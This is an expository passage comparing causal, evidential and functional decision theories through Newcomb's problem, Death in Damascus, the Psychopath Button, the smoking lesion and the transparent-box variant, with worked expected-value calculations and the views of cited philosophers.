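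The blogger's more useful point was that an adversarial world differs from a changeable one. People may stop clicking on an advertisement because the product has gone out of fashion or, in the adversarial model, to spite the advertiser. In the changeable world, a deterministic strategy does not affect the outcomes, and a good model of fashion may do much better than a rule designed to withstand spite. The man with the sealed deck is adversarial, so the game-theoretic treatment is right for him. Most forecasters face something in between, such as drivers and voters who respond to a forecast without caring whether it comes true. A worst-case guarantee still holds against them, but it doesn't use what the forecaster knows about how they respond.

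## Causal decision theory: holding the prediction fixed

According to causal decision theory (CDT), we should judge each act by what it would cause and hold fixed everything it can't affect. In Newcomb's problem, the closed box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, so we should hold its contents fixed. If we do the same in each round of a repeated Newcomb's problem, someone who takes both boxes every time has nothing to regret.

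### The formula

To make this exact, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, divide each possible state of the world into two parts. The first part, *K*, covers everything the act can't influence, such as what is in the closed box. The second, *C*, covers everything it can. The value of an act *A* is then

U(A) = Σ Pr(K) × ( Σ Pr(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A) ),

where Pr is the agent's credence, *u* is how much the agent values the result, the outer sum runs over the possible *K* and the inner one over the possible *C*. For each way the fixed facts might be, we work out what the act would probably lead to. We then average these results, weighting each by the agent's credence in those facts. The weight is Pr(K), the same for every act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) puts Pr(K | A) there instead.

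In Newcomb's problem, let *m* be the agent's credence that the closed box is full, and suppose that the agent values each extra dollar equally. The two options are worth

- closed box only: m × $1,000,000
- both boxes: m × $1,001,000 + (1 − m) × $1,000 = m × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever *m* is, as Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, shows.

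The predictor's accuracy appears in neither line, though it can affect *m*. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent who fully expects to take both boxes then has a credence of 0.01 that the closed box is full, and values taking only the closed box at $10,000 and taking both at $11,000. An agent who fully expects to take only the closed box has a credence of 0.99, and values the same options at $990,000 and $991,000. Both agents value taking both boxes $1,000 more than taking only the closed box.

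Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published one of the first versions of CDT, started from conditional sentences. Their *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981) holds that someone facing a major decision should ask of each act what would happen if they performed it. The answer depends on how we read "if". Most causal decision theorists imagine a world just like ours until shortly before the act, make the smallest change that would produce a different act, and let events continue. The closed box therefore has the same contents whichever choice we imagine. This is the second reading of a response function distinguished earlier, the chance that *would result* from stating a different number.

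Statisticians express the same idea with interventions. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, represents a situation as a set of equations, each showing how one variable depends on its causes. To find what an act would cause, he replaces the equation that normally determines the act with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The prediction doesn't depend on the act in these equations, so setting the act doesn't change it.

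### The case for taking both boxes

Suppose the closed box has a glass back, and a friend of the chooser stands behind it. The friend sees either a million dollars or nothing, and in either case hopes the chooser takes both boxes, because that brings $1,000 more. The chooser can't see into the box but knows what the friend would advise. Kment, who traces the argument to Nozick, replaces the friend with the chooser's better-informed self. If the chooser already knows what they would do after looking, they can do it without looking.

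Before the choice, the friend can check whether the box is full, but no one can yet check whether the predictor was correct, because that depends partly on what the chooser does next. A causal decision theorist therefore has a reason to prefer a payoff table with the columns "full" and "empty", since the chooser can't affect whether the box is full.

Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) objected that dominance reasoning assumes the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, which they aren't here. Causal decision theorists reply that only causal independence matters. David Lewis argued that ignoring the difference leads to "an irrational policy of managing the news". Taking only the closed box gives the agent good news about its contents but doesn't put any money into it.

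Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT because of a different example, but they doubt that Newcomb's problem shows that it is irrational. Someone who wants to know how well an act would turn out has some reason to consider only the possibilities in which they perform it, and in most of those the predictor foresaw the act.

James Joyce, whose 1999 book is one of the fullest defenses of CDT, extended the theory to cases where an act could lead to any of several outcomes by chance. He wrote of Newcomb's problem that he was "convinced that causal decision theory has it right here". Sjölander complains that Joyce gave no formal reason, and makes the same complaint about two defenders of the opposite verdict. Sjölander argues that without an agreed measure of how well a decision theory performs, it is hard to do more than trade opinions.

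Philosophers remain divided. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 39% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned toward taking both boxes, and about 31% toward taking only one. The rest gave other answers, such as being undecided or not knowing the problem well enough. Readers who wrote to *Scientific American* had favored one box by more than two to one, so taking both seems to be more popular among professional philosophers than among the magazine's readers.

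### A bet about the past

Holding the past fixed gives a stranger result in an example by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, which Kment discusses. You are certain that yesterday's state of the world and the laws of nature together determine everything you do today. You can raise your arm or not, and either way you are betting that they determine that you will *not* raise it.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
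|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

You can't affect yesterday or the laws of nature, so a follower of CDT holds the claim's truth fixed. If your credence that it is true is *c*, raising your arm has an expected value of 11*c* − 1 dollars and not raising it has an expected value of 11*c* − 10, so raising it is $9 better whatever *c* is. But you know in advance that if you raise your arm, the claim is false and you lose $1, and that if you don't, it is true and you win $1.

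The friend who can see the past is less help here. The friend knows which column is actual, but one of the two entries in that column describes something that can't happen. With a fallible predictor, all four entries in Newcomb's table are possible, so someone could accept this objection and still take both boxes in that case. Kment's own theory uses EDT on the assumption that facts beyond your influence determine your act, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. It then averages the two, weighting each by how likely you think its assumption is. The theory agrees with CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem but not others.

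### When the guess does cause the outcome

CDT gives a different answer to a Runyon-style bet, because there the outcome belongs in *C*. If the jack squirts cider only when someone accepts the bet, accepting would cause the loss, so a follower of CDT declines. A follower of CDT who wants a low Brier loss also considers how announcing a forecast would change the event. They would announce 1/2 to a threshold adversary who waits to hear the forecast, and would announce that the theater's appeal is certain to succeed.

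Newcomb's problem turns into a case like this if the contents of the box can still change. Suppose the agent has credence *h* that a hidden mechanism will empty the closed box if they take both, regardless of what the predictor put there. Taking only the closed box is still worth m × $1,000,000, but taking both is now worth

$1,000 + (1 − h) × m × $1,000,000.

Taking one box is better if *h* × *m* is greater than 0.001. If *m* is 1/2, a credence in the mechanism of just over 1 in 500 is enough. Someone who takes one box when a stranger offers the game in real life may therefore be following CDT and suspecting a trick.

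The sealed deck is a harder case. The opponent primes the jack in advance if he expects a forecast below 1/2. A follower of CDT holds the jack's state fixed, so their best forecast is their credence that it is primed.

But if the opponent guesses with 99% accuracy, that credence depends on what the forecaster expects to announce. A forecaster who is about to announce 0.01 should be 99% sure that the jack is primed, which makes 0.99 the better forecast. Once they are about to announce 0.99, they should be 99% sure that it isn't primed, which makes 0.01 better. Every decision therefore gives the forecaster a reason to reverse it. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where becoming surer of taking both boxes only makes the agent surer that the closed box is empty, and taking both still looks better.

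### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper illustrated this instability with an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book written weeks in advance and based on highly reliable predictions. The man dies only if he is in the city named in the book. He knows all this and must decide whether to stay or go.

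Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that the two cities don't have to be equally attractive. Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the journey to Aleppo costs 0.1. Let *a* be the man's credence that the book names Aleppo. He survives in Damascus if Death is in Aleppo, and survives in Aleppo if Death is in Damascus, so the options are worth

- stay in Damascus: a
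- go to Aleppo: (1 − a) − 0.1 = 0.9 − a.

They tie when *a* is 0.45. If *a* is higher, he should stay, and if it is lower, he should go.

Suppose the predictions are 99% accurate. Once the man has decided to go to Aleppo, *a* rises to 0.99. Staying is then worth 0.99 and going is worth −0.09, so he should stay. But if he decides to stay, *a* falls to 0.01. Staying is then worth 0.01 and going is worth 0.89, so he should go. CDT gives clear advice at every point, but deciding to follow it changes *a*, and CDT then recommends the other option.

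### The Psychopath Button

In Death in Damascus, few people have a strong opinion about which city the man should choose. Andy Egan argued in 2007 that CDT also goes wrong in unstable cases where one option seems plainly irrational. In his best-known example, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but would much rather live in a world with them than die. He is fairly sure he isn't a psychopath, but he is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

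To see how the problem works, we can give it some numbers. Let not pressing be worth 0, pressing be worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, and *s* be his credence that he is one. Pressing is then worth

10(1 − s) − 90s = 10 − 100s,

which is positive when *s* is below 0.1. If Paul starts with *s* at 0.05, pressing is worth 5, and CDT favors it. But deciding to press is strong evidence that he is a psychopath. If it raises *s* to 0.95, he should expect pressing to be worth −85.

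This case is more troubling for CDT than Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes doesn't empty the closed box, so a causal decision theorist can treat the likely loss as bad luck that the choice reveals but doesn't cause. But if Paul is a psychopath, pressing the button kills him. Egan objects that CDT endorses an act the agent confidently expects to *cause* the worse result, which is just what the theory should prevent.

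Armendt replies to a companion example in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She is a trained shot, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Before she decides, she thinks she probably lacks the lesion, so CDT favors shooting.

Armendt argues that Egan takes advice based on Mary's initial beliefs and applies it after those beliefs have changed. By the time Mary confidently expects to miss, CDT favors not shooting. Likewise, when Paul confidently expects the button to kill him, CDT favors not pressing it. Armendt adds that the intuition against shooting comes from taking one step of deliberation and then stopping for no stated reason. If Mary takes another step, her decision not to shoot becomes evidence that her aim is good, and shooting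 looks better again.

This answers the charge that CDT recommends doing what one currently expects to be disastrous. It explains less well why most people think Paul should not press the button. He may press it or not, depending on when he stops thinking, and someone who acts on a first impression will press it.

Bales (2020) defends CDT in *Intentions and instability*, arguing that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions, a view many philosophers find plausible on other grounds. Ahmed (2010), a critic of CDT, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute the theory, Egan's cases don't either.

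### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 theory evaluated acts evidentially, later proposed a test to supplement it. An option is *ratifiable* if no other act looks better once the agent supposes that they have made a final decision to choose it and adopts the credences they would then have.

In Newcomb's problem, someone who has chosen only the closed box should be 99% sure that it is full. They would then expect $990,000 from it and $991,000 from both boxes, so their choice isn't ratifiable. Someone who has chosen both boxes should expect $11,000 from them and $10,000 from the closed box alone, so that choice is ratifiable. An evidential theory that includes the ratifiability test therefore gives the causal answer, which is to take both boxes.

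Ratifiability plays much the same role for acts as self-consistency does for forecasts, and both can be impossible to satisfy. No forecast is self-consistent against the threshold adversary, and no choice is ratifiable in Death in Damascus, since the man would rather be in the other city whichever he chooses. Paul has no ratifiable choice either. If he has decided to press, he should refrain, and if he has decided to refrain, he is probably not a psychopath and should press. Isaacs and Levinstein reject ratifiability as a requirement partly because it sometimes forbids every option, which doesn't help an agent who must do something.

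Jeffrey later questioned whether Newcomb's problem is a genuine decision. In *Decision*, he points out that a story can supply so many conditional probabilities that nothing is left for the agent to decide. Suppose the predictor correctly predicts 99% of people who take one box and 99% of people who take both, and that 99% of its one-box predictions are correct. An agent who applies all three figures to their own case must, by the rules of probability, have a credence of exactly 1/2 that they will take one box. But an agent who is making up their mind should be able to become surer of what they will do.

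The objection applies only if the story fixes the third figure. If it fixes only the first two, the third can change as the agent deliberates. For example, an agent who has become 99% sure of taking both boxes should give a one-box prediction only a 50% chance of being correct. The usual versions of Newcomb's problem require only the first two figures to be fixed.

### Deliberating to an equilibrium

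Brian Skyrms suggested in the early 1980s treating deliberation as a process that takes time. The agent compares the options using their current credences, then becomes somewhat more confident that they will choose whichever looks better. This changes their credence about what the predictor did, so they compare the options again. The process stops at a *deliberational equilibrium*, where further thought gives the agent no reason to change their credences. In Death in Damascus, this happens when the two cities look equally good.

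The table shows how the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo changes from a starting value of 0.9 if the prediction is 99% accurate. At each step, he adds to his credence a fraction of the value of going minus the value of staying, so it falls when staying looks better.

| Step | Adds a quarter of the difference | Adds the whole difference |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
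| 2 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

Both columns approach 0.449, where his credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45 and the options tie. The cautious deliberator gets close in a few steps. The hasty one swings back and forth, and each swing is only 4% smaller than the last. Retraining a model on the data it produces can oscillate in the same way, and smaller steps help there too.

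Causal decision theorists disagree about why the equilibrium matters. Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person would always be in equilibrium, and that the story about deliberation just helps us see that such a state exists. On his view, to be in that state is to perform a *mixed act*, so a man with a credence of 0.449 in going to Aleppo performs an act that is 44.9% going and 55.1% staying.

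Joyce argues that an agent should use all the relevant, freely available evidence before deciding. The man's inclination to go to Aleppo is freely available evidence of where Death will be, and he hasn't used all of that evidence until he reaches equilibrium. At equilibrium, he can pick either city.

Armendt thinks neither requirement is necessary. He holds that CDT gives correct advice at every moment, including before equilibrium, based on the agent's beliefs at that moment. Thinking takes time and effort, so it can be rational to stop early. He also doubts that people could calculate the equilibrium in realistic cases, where the payoffs and probabilities are rarely simple. With more than two options, a stable equilibrium may not exist. But he agrees that uninterrupted deliberation usually ends in a tie, so he recommends that someone who recognizes a problem of this kind "just pick", a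 shortcut that all three accounts can accept.

The man can foresee that he will regret his choice, whichever city he picks. Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against an act, and the equilibrium state is meant to avoid it. Joyce and Armendt accept the regret, since no city would be free of it. (A coin toss that Death couldn't foresee would give the man a real chance of escape, but the story can rule that out.)

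At equilibrium, the man values each option at 0.45, although the predictions are so accurate that he will survive only about 1% of the time. That value is right for someone who doesn't yet know which city he will pick. Once he picks Aleppo, he should be nearly certain that he has paid for the journey and will die anyway. Yet the equilibrium gives him no reason to prefer staying, even though the cost of the journey is the only loss he can be sure of avoiding.

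The result for Paul is harder to accept. Suppose 95% of people who press the button are psychopaths and 1% of those who don't are. Paul is then in equilibrium when his credence that he will press is about 0.096. At that point his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.1, so pressing is worth exactly 0, the same as refraining. If 1,000 people like Paul reach this state and break the tie in proportion to their credences, about 96 will press. If pressing is still as strong a sign of psychopathy, about 91 of those will die. The average result is about −8 per person, when everyone could have had 0 by not pressing.

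A defender can reply that breaking a tie at random is unrelated to being a psychopath. Only a tenth of those who press would then be psychopaths, and the average result of pressing would be 0, as CDT predicts. But pressing would then no longer be the evidence of psychopathy that Egan described, so the reply changes the problem. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius and David Wallace's account of mixed decisions has a related fault, because in many of Egan's cases it depends on a mistaken calculation of expected utility. He tentatively prefers Joyce's version, in which the agent picks an option once deliberation has settled.

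*Cheating Death in Damascus* rejects these repairs because they keep CDT's division between what an act can affect and what it can't. A predictor may have based its prediction on a model of how the agent decides, but CDT holds the prediction fixed even when the agent considers what would happen if it decided differently.

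## Evidential and policy-based theories: letting the prediction vary

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and policy-based theories both let the prediction vary with the choice. EDT does this because the choice is evidence about what the predictor did. Policy-based theories do it because the predictor may have modeled the procedure the agent uses to choose. Both recommend taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, but they disagree when the agent can see inside it.

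### The evidential formula

EDT judges an act by the outcomes to expect given that the agent performs it. In the version of the formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the value of an act *A* is

U(A) = Σ Pr(S | A) × u(S, A),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *S*, Pr is the agent's credence and *u* is how much the agent values the result. The weight on a state can differ from one act to another, even if the acts have no effect on that state.

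In Newcomb's problem, let *m*₁ be the agent's credence that the closed box is full given that they take only that box, and *m*₂ their credence that it is full given that they take both. The options are worth

- closed box only: m₁ × $1,000,000
- both boxes: m₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking one box is better if *m*₁ − *m*₂ is greater than 0.001, which is the small sum divided by the large one. Sjölander derives the same condition for any two sums. If the predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both, the condition is met when that accuracy is above 0.5005, the threshold given earlier.

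EDT can recommend taking both boxes even when the predictor has a high overall success rate. Suppose 99% of people take both boxes and the predictor always predicts that choice. The predictor is right 99% of the time, but the closed box is empty whatever anyone does, so *m*₁ and *m*₂ are both 0 and EDT recommends taking both.

The formula also works only if the agent is at least slightly unsure what they will do. Pr(S | A) is undefined when *A* has probability 0, so an agent who is certain of taking both boxes can't evaluate taking one. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) credits the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the observation that a follower of EDT might do anything if their starting credences are extreme enough.

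### Ahmed's bets

Arif Ahmed defends EDT partly with bets in which CDT's advice looks self-defeating. In the earlier bet about the past, EDT recommends not raising your arm, which you know will win the bet. A second bet, which Kment also discusses, is about a law of nature.

Suppose you are 99% confident in a principle *L*. If *L* is true, it is a law that, together with the state of the world yesterday, determines everything you do today. You must either assert *L* or deny it, and you care only about saying something true. Your choice gives you no evidence about *L*, so evidential decision theory (EDT) assigns a value of 0.99 to asserting it and 0.01 to denying it.

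CDT asks what would happen if you chose differently and yesterday stayed the same.

| | If you asserted L, you would be | If you denied L, you would be |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and you will assert it | right | right |
| L is true and you will deny it | wrong | wrong |
| L is false | wrong | right |

In the first row, yesterday's state and *L* together determine that you assert *L*. If you denied *L* and yesterday's state were the same, *L* would have to be false, and your denial would be right. Denying *L* therefore never does worse than asserting it, and does better if *L* is false. On this reading of "if", denying *L* is the rational choice under CDT, even though you are 99% sure that *L* is true.

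James Joyce, a defender of CDT, replied to a similar bet in 2016. He held that if the past and the laws settle what you do, you don't really have a choice, so you should compare your options only on the assumption that the past and the laws leave both open. Kment answers with another bet, in which you are almost certain that determinism is true. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it isn't. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it isn't. By Joyce's reasoning, you should ignore the possibility you think almost certain and bet against determinism to win $1.

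These bets are good evidence against holding the past fixed when the past and the laws determine the act, but they don't show that an agent should respond to every correlation between an act and the world.

### The smoking lesion

The standard objection to EDT is an example from Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer, while people without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

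Suppose also that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. An agent who smokes then has a 0.108 chance of avoiding cancer, and one who refrains has a 0.892 chance. EDT values smoking at $109,000 and refraining at $892,000, so it recommends refraining. But refraining doesn't remove the lesion, so the agent gives up $1,000 without reducing the risk of cancer. Statisticians call this *confounding*, where a common cause produces an association between two things when neither affects the other.

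The example has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Something outside the agent's control settles whether they get the equivalent of $1,000,000, and the agent then decides whether to take a sure $1,000. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent must treat the two cases alike, either smoking and taking both boxes or refraining and taking only one.

Ellery Eells and others defended EDT with the *tickle defense*, which holds that the agent has more evidence than the example suggests. Suppose the lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving (the "tickle"). An agent who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion. Among people with the craving, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who resist, so smoking is no further evidence of cancer and EDT recommends smoking.

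The defense works only if people can recognize the relevant inclination in themselves. If the lesion made people reach for a cigarette without first affecting anything they could notice, the act would still be evidence of the lesion.

The tickle defense can also lead EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. If the predictor relies on inclinations that the agent can notice, the agent's choice adds no evidence about the prediction beyond those inclinations. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the defense can produce a version of EDT that smokes and takes both boxes. A defender who wants to smoke but take one box could reply that the predictor modeled the whole deliberation, which the agent's feelings beforehand don't fully reveal.

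*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives an example to which the tickle defense doesn't apply. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if there are no termites and she would pay, or if there are termites and she wouldn't.

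If she receives the letter and pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she receives it and refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. The correlation here comes from the rule for sending letters, so knowing her own desires doesn't remove it.

If 1% of houses have termites and the predictor is never wrong, homeowners who would pay lose an average of $10,990, because the 99% without termites all receive letters and pay. Homeowners who would refuse lose an average of $10,000. They receive letters only when they have termites, but they don't have termites more often than those who would pay.

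### Choosing the output of a procedure

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion by considering which binding commitments a follower of CDT would make in advance. They would commit to taking only one box if they could do so before the prediction, because that would cause the predictor to fill the box. They would refuse to commit to not smoking, because the commitment wouldn't affect the lesion.

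*Functional decision theory* (FDT) tries to capture this difference without a binding promise. An agent following FDT treats their decision as the output of a fixed procedure, which takes in beliefs, goals and observations and produces an act. They then ask which output of that procedure would be best. In Newcomb's problem, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The predictor modeled how I decide, so its model and I are running the same procedure, or nearly the same one.
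2. Two runs of one procedure on the same input give the same output, just as two working calculators both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048.
3. If my procedure outputs "one box", the predictor's model almost certainly did too. The closed box is then 99% likely to be full, and I can expect $990,000.
4. If my procedure outputs "both boxes", the closed box is 99% likely to be empty, and I can expect $11,000.
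5. The first output is better, so I take one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the act and the prediction *subjunctively depend* on the same procedure, meaning that both would be different if its output were different. The procedure doesn't change the prediction retroactively. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world subjunctively depend on the same arithmetic. If both happen to be pink, their colors don't depend on each other, because painting one green wouldn't change the other.

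The formula looks like CDT's version with interventions:

U(A) = Σ Pr(S | do(procedure outputs A)) × u(S, A).

The word "do" marks an intervention, which CDT applies to the act and FDT applies to the output of the decision procedure. Supposing a different output means supposing both a different act and a different prediction, so an agent who follows FDT and has settled on one box has no reason to switch at the last moment.

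The lesion doesn't depend on a model of anyone's decisions, so FDT recommends smoking. Under FDT, the homeowner also shouldn't pay, because her decision procedure affects whether the letter arrives but not whether she has termites. In Death in Damascus, FDT recommends that the man stay and save the cost of the journey, since Death would have foreseen either choice.

FDT sometimes recommends taking both boxes. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a predictor who bases predictions only on eye color, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed follower of FDT also takes both, because changing the output of their decision procedure wouldn't change their eye color. EDT also recommends taking both if the agent knows their own eye color. If they don't, and most people with other eye colors take one box, then taking one box is evidence that their eyes aren't blue and that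 the predictor expected them to take one box, so EDT may recommend it.

*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, applies similar reasoning to whole policies, which are rules that give an act for every observation the agent might make. The agent evaluates each policy using the credences they had before observing anything, then follows the best one. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Dai's theory as a forerunner of FDT. They prefer a version of FDT that also compares policies, but say the choice of version makes no difference to the examples in their paper.

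### When both boxes are transparent

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, EDT and FDT both value taking one box at $990,000. They give different recommendations in Gary Drescher's *transparent Newcomb problem*, where the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees that both are full.

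CDT still recommends taking both boxes, and EDT now does too. The agent can see the million, so taking both boxes can't be evidence that it is missing. Taking both is therefore worth $1,001,000, and taking one is worth $1,000,000.

FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. The agent uses what they see only to identify which output they are choosing, namely what their procedure does when both boxes are full. The predictor's decision depended on that output. A policy-based theory therefore compares these two policies, where the agent takes the $1,000 whenever the second box is empty and the predictor is 99% accurate:

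| On seeing two full boxes | Chance that the second box is full | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | 0.01 | $11,000 |

The averages include people who find the second box empty. An agent who sees that both boxes are full isn't one of them, and many philosophers think this is reason enough to take both.

### Leaving visible money behind

An opponent would say that leaving the $1,000 is plainly irrational, because the agent can see the million and knows nobody will take it away. On this view, the supposition that taking both boxes would leave the second one empty contradicts what the agent sees.

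The objection looks stronger with a larger sum. Suppose the first box holds $900,000 instead of $1,000. The policy of leaving that box behind is still worth about $999,000 on average, while taking both is worth $910,000. A follower of FDT who sees both boxes full would therefore leave $900,000 behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an example from Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveler dying in the desert and will take them to the city only if they will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the traveler gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. The driver can foresee this and leaves the traveler in the desert. FDT recommends paying, and many people agree that the traveler should pay.

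The two cases have the same structure. In both, someone provides a large benefit only after predicting that the recipient will later give up $1,000 they could safely keep. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people who would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes are responding to how the story is told. But they acknowledge that the driver has saved the traveler's life. If people think the traveler should pay out of gratitude or fairness, their opinion gives less support to leaving the $1,000 behind in the transparent-box case, where they owe the predictor nothing.

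Another reply is that followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if someone warned them about the game early enough. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to perform it without being bound. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, reject this step. They accept that an agent may have good reason to bind themselves today and to wish tomorrow that they hadn't.

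EDT has another problem here, because its followers would pay for a blindfold. They expect to take both boxes if they see the million, and expect the predictor to know this. Economists usually assume that an ideally rational person never expects learning something to make them worse off. A follower of FDT doesn't need the blindfold, since they would leave the $1,000 even if they saw the million.

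Neither side can win this argument by describing the agent's situation more carefully. They agree that the million is visible and that an agent who would take both boxes would probably never have seen it. They disagree about whether the second fact still matters after the agent has looked. (Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the fact that followers of FDT tend to end up richer.)

### Supposing that a procedure had a different output

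Another objection is that an agent using FDT must suppose something impossible. A mathematical function has the same output for a given input in every possible world. If a procedure outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "both boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a *counterpossible*, and they do not agree on how to evaluate one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

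Asking what would happen if the agent used a different procedure doesn't help, because the predictor modeled the agent's actual procedure. To keep the prediction matched to the act, the agent would have to imagine that the predictor had foreseen the replacement, which brings back the original difficulty.

They reply that people already reason fairly well about impossible things. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Mathematicians can work out what would follow if it were false, without knowing whether that would be a contradiction. An agent who hasn't yet worked out what they will do is in a similar position. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a follower of FDT to be nearly certain of taking one box, so that agent has to consider an output they are nearly certain is impossible.

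FDT also needs an account of similarity, because few predictors run an exact copy of the agent they are predicting. *Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts that the theory is incomplete without such an account, but says the right answer is clear in the cases it discusses.

FDT's formula requires a diagram of what depends on the procedure, which isn't always clear, and different diagrams can lead to different recommendations. In the Psychopath Button case, the diagram favored in the paper treats being a psychopath as a matter of what one would do in various situations. If Paul's procedure output "press", he would be a psychopath, so under FDT he should not press.

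The paper uses a different diagram for a version of the shooting example. One person in five has a lesion that makes them miss. A hit is worth 10 and a miss is worth −30, so the average value of a shot is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. On one reading of the example, the lesion sometimes controls the act directly and bypasses the person's reasoning. FDT then recommends shooting whenever the reasoning is in control, even though people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't.

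The paper notes that one could model the Psychopath Button this way too. With the earlier numbers, Paul starts with a credence of 0.05 that he is a psychopath. Pressing is then worth 5, so he should press under FDT. FDT's advantage over CDT in this case therefore depends on what psychopathy is and how it affects decisions, which the theory doesn't settle.

These problems have affected how philosophers received the theory. *On Functional Decision Theory* is by a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. The referee thought the account was wrong and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper.

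### Kment's intermediate account

Kment derives his mixture of EDT and CDT from the single principle that, when comparing options, you should hold fixed every fact your decision can't affect and evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts.

In Ahmed's bet about the past, raising your arm is compatible with the past and the laws only if they determine that you raise it, in which case you lose. Under CDT, you evaluate raising your arm by imagining that you raise it and win. Kment regards this as wishful thinking, because you already know that it can't happen.

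In Newcomb's problem, the theory recommends one box if you are certain that facts beyond your influence determine your choice, and both boxes if you are certain that they don't. Otherwise it takes a weighted average. Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate in either case and that, before deliberating, you think you are equally likely to choose either option. If your credence that such facts determine your choice is 1/2, taking one box is worth about $663,000 and taking both is worth about $338,000.

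The evidential value gets a weight of 1/3 here rather than 1/2. If the facts determine your choice, there is a 1/2 chance that they rule out the option you are evaluating, and under Kment's principle you ignore that possibility. With these assumptions, taking one box has the higher value once your credence that the facts determine your choice exceeds about 0.2%. Most people who are unsure about determinism would therefore take one box, so the theory is closer to EDT in practice than it first appears.

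Kment discusses an objection, which goes back to Teddy Seidenfeld and Ahmed, that the advice changes too abruptly. Suppose you are certain that the past gives one of your options a 99.99% chance without making it inevitable. Taking one box is then worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If you become certain that the past makes one option inevitable, the values change to $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. It seems odd that removing a 0.01% chance should matter so much.

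Kment replies that a relevant credence also jumps. Your credence that the closed box is full, given that taking only that box is *compatible* with the past, is 0.5 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. This explains the source of the jump but will persuade only someone who already accepts that compatibility with the past is what matters.

### A decision theory as a cause

Sjölander compares the theories by asking which one a policymaker should promote if education could make everyone follow it. In his model, a person's decision theory is a variable that can have effects of its own, and he ranks theories by the average result if everyone followed them.

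He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT under two assumptions. People must have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses, and the theory must affect their results only through the acts it recommends. The smoking lesion satisfies the second assumption, because a lesion doesn't respond to how people make decisions.

Sjölander also proposes a *personal decision theory*, on which each person should do what would be best for them. Suppose smoking is better for 60% of people and worse for the other 40%, and everyone gets 1 for the better option and 0 for the worse. Under CDT, which he defines in terms of average effects, everyone should smoke, for an average of 0.6. Under personal decision theory, the average is 1. But his proof assumes that people know exactly how each option would turn out for them, so the theory gives little guidance to anyone who is uncertain.

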